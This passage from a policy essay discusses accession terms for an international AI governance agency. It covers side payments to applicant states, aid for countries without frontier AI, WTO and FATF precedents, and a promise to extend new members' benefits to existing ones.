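A host could gain from waiting in one situation, when it has just imported a large stock of chips. Those chips will run for years whether or not the host joins, and companies that want to avoid the agency's rules might pay extra to use them. Members can prevent this by attaching the conditions to the sale of the chips. If they wait until the host applies, they will have given up much of their bargaining power.

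### A state with no frontier AI

Most countries have neither frontier developers nor large data centres, so they have little to inspect and could do the members little harm by staying out. In the example, such an applicant might gain 6 itself and bring each member 2. The formula then gives a payment of zero, as in the first row.

A country with no chips that accepts a limit on training gives up the option of building a powerful model later, and the founders may already have theirs. It could reasonably ask for access to safe models and for technical help in return. Ho and colleagues warn that access alone may do little for countries that lack reliable internet, trained people or local companies to make use of it. Helping with those would cost the members more than providing access to a model.

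The administrative burden should be small. Trager and colleagues would let the agency monitor companies on behalf of governments that cannot afford a technical regulator of their own. The home state would still need laws to punish a company that broke the rules, but would not need a staff of AI experts.

A published list of what such states must accept would make it harder for members to treat these states as precedents, as WTO members did with Vanuatu. The list would be like the WTO's benchmarks for its poorest applicants, but binding on members. It should also set out what the states will receive. If each state negotiated its own aid package, the last ones to join could hold out for more, and there might be more than a hundred of them.

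A country in this position loses little by waiting a year or two to see whether the agency works. The delay may worry members more, because a company could avoid the rules by shipping its chips to any nonmember with enough electricity. Members could offer early joiners a vote on how the agency revises its threshold, which would cost no money and give these countries some say over limits that may one day apply to them.

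### Would unequal terms cost the agency its legitimacy?

A small group of like-minded states can agree on rules faster than the whole world can, but Ho and colleagues warn that the group may then find it harder to enlist others, a concern Trager and colleagues share. Extra obligations for latecomers would make enlisting them harder still. A government that had no part in writing the rules, and must accept stricter ones than the founders did, has good reason to suspect that the agency exists to keep it behind. The nuclear precedent will not reassure it, since IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

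There is good evidence that governments put up with unequal treatment when membership is worth enough to them. Dozens have accepted it to join the WTO. A few rich countries founded the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, and it wrote its rules without most of the world. But according to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with those rules rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

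But countries can replace a good part of what an AI agency would offer, which they cannot easily do with access to foreign banks or to the WTO's markets. The agency would also depend more on its members' goodwill after they join. If a resentful member were as slow to report a new data centre as China was to report its subsidies to the WTO, a dangerous training run could be over before anyone knew about it.

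So the objection is stronger for AI than for trade, at least against terms that single out one country without explanation. A formula that also binds the founders should cause much less resentment.

A host state that joined early and accepted inspections would also resent seeing a rival power paid to join after staying out. The founders could promise that any benefit they give a new member will go to every existing member as well. This is the MFN rule in reverse. It would make the founders bargain harder, for the reason Bond and colleagues give, because they would have to extend each concession to every member, and states thinking of holding out would know that.

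The promise could also be too expensive to keep. In the example, admitting the harmful applicant is worth 120 to the three members together, and they pay it 30. If ten earlier joiners could each claim the same 30, the total bill would be 330, and the members would rather leave the applicant outside. The founders might therefore limit the promise to general benefits, such as chip supply and technical help, and exclude payments for specific acts. The agency could then compensate a state for shutting down a data centre without owing anything to states that had none. It would need to limit this compensation to data centres built before a cut-off date, so that no state built one just to be paid for closing it.
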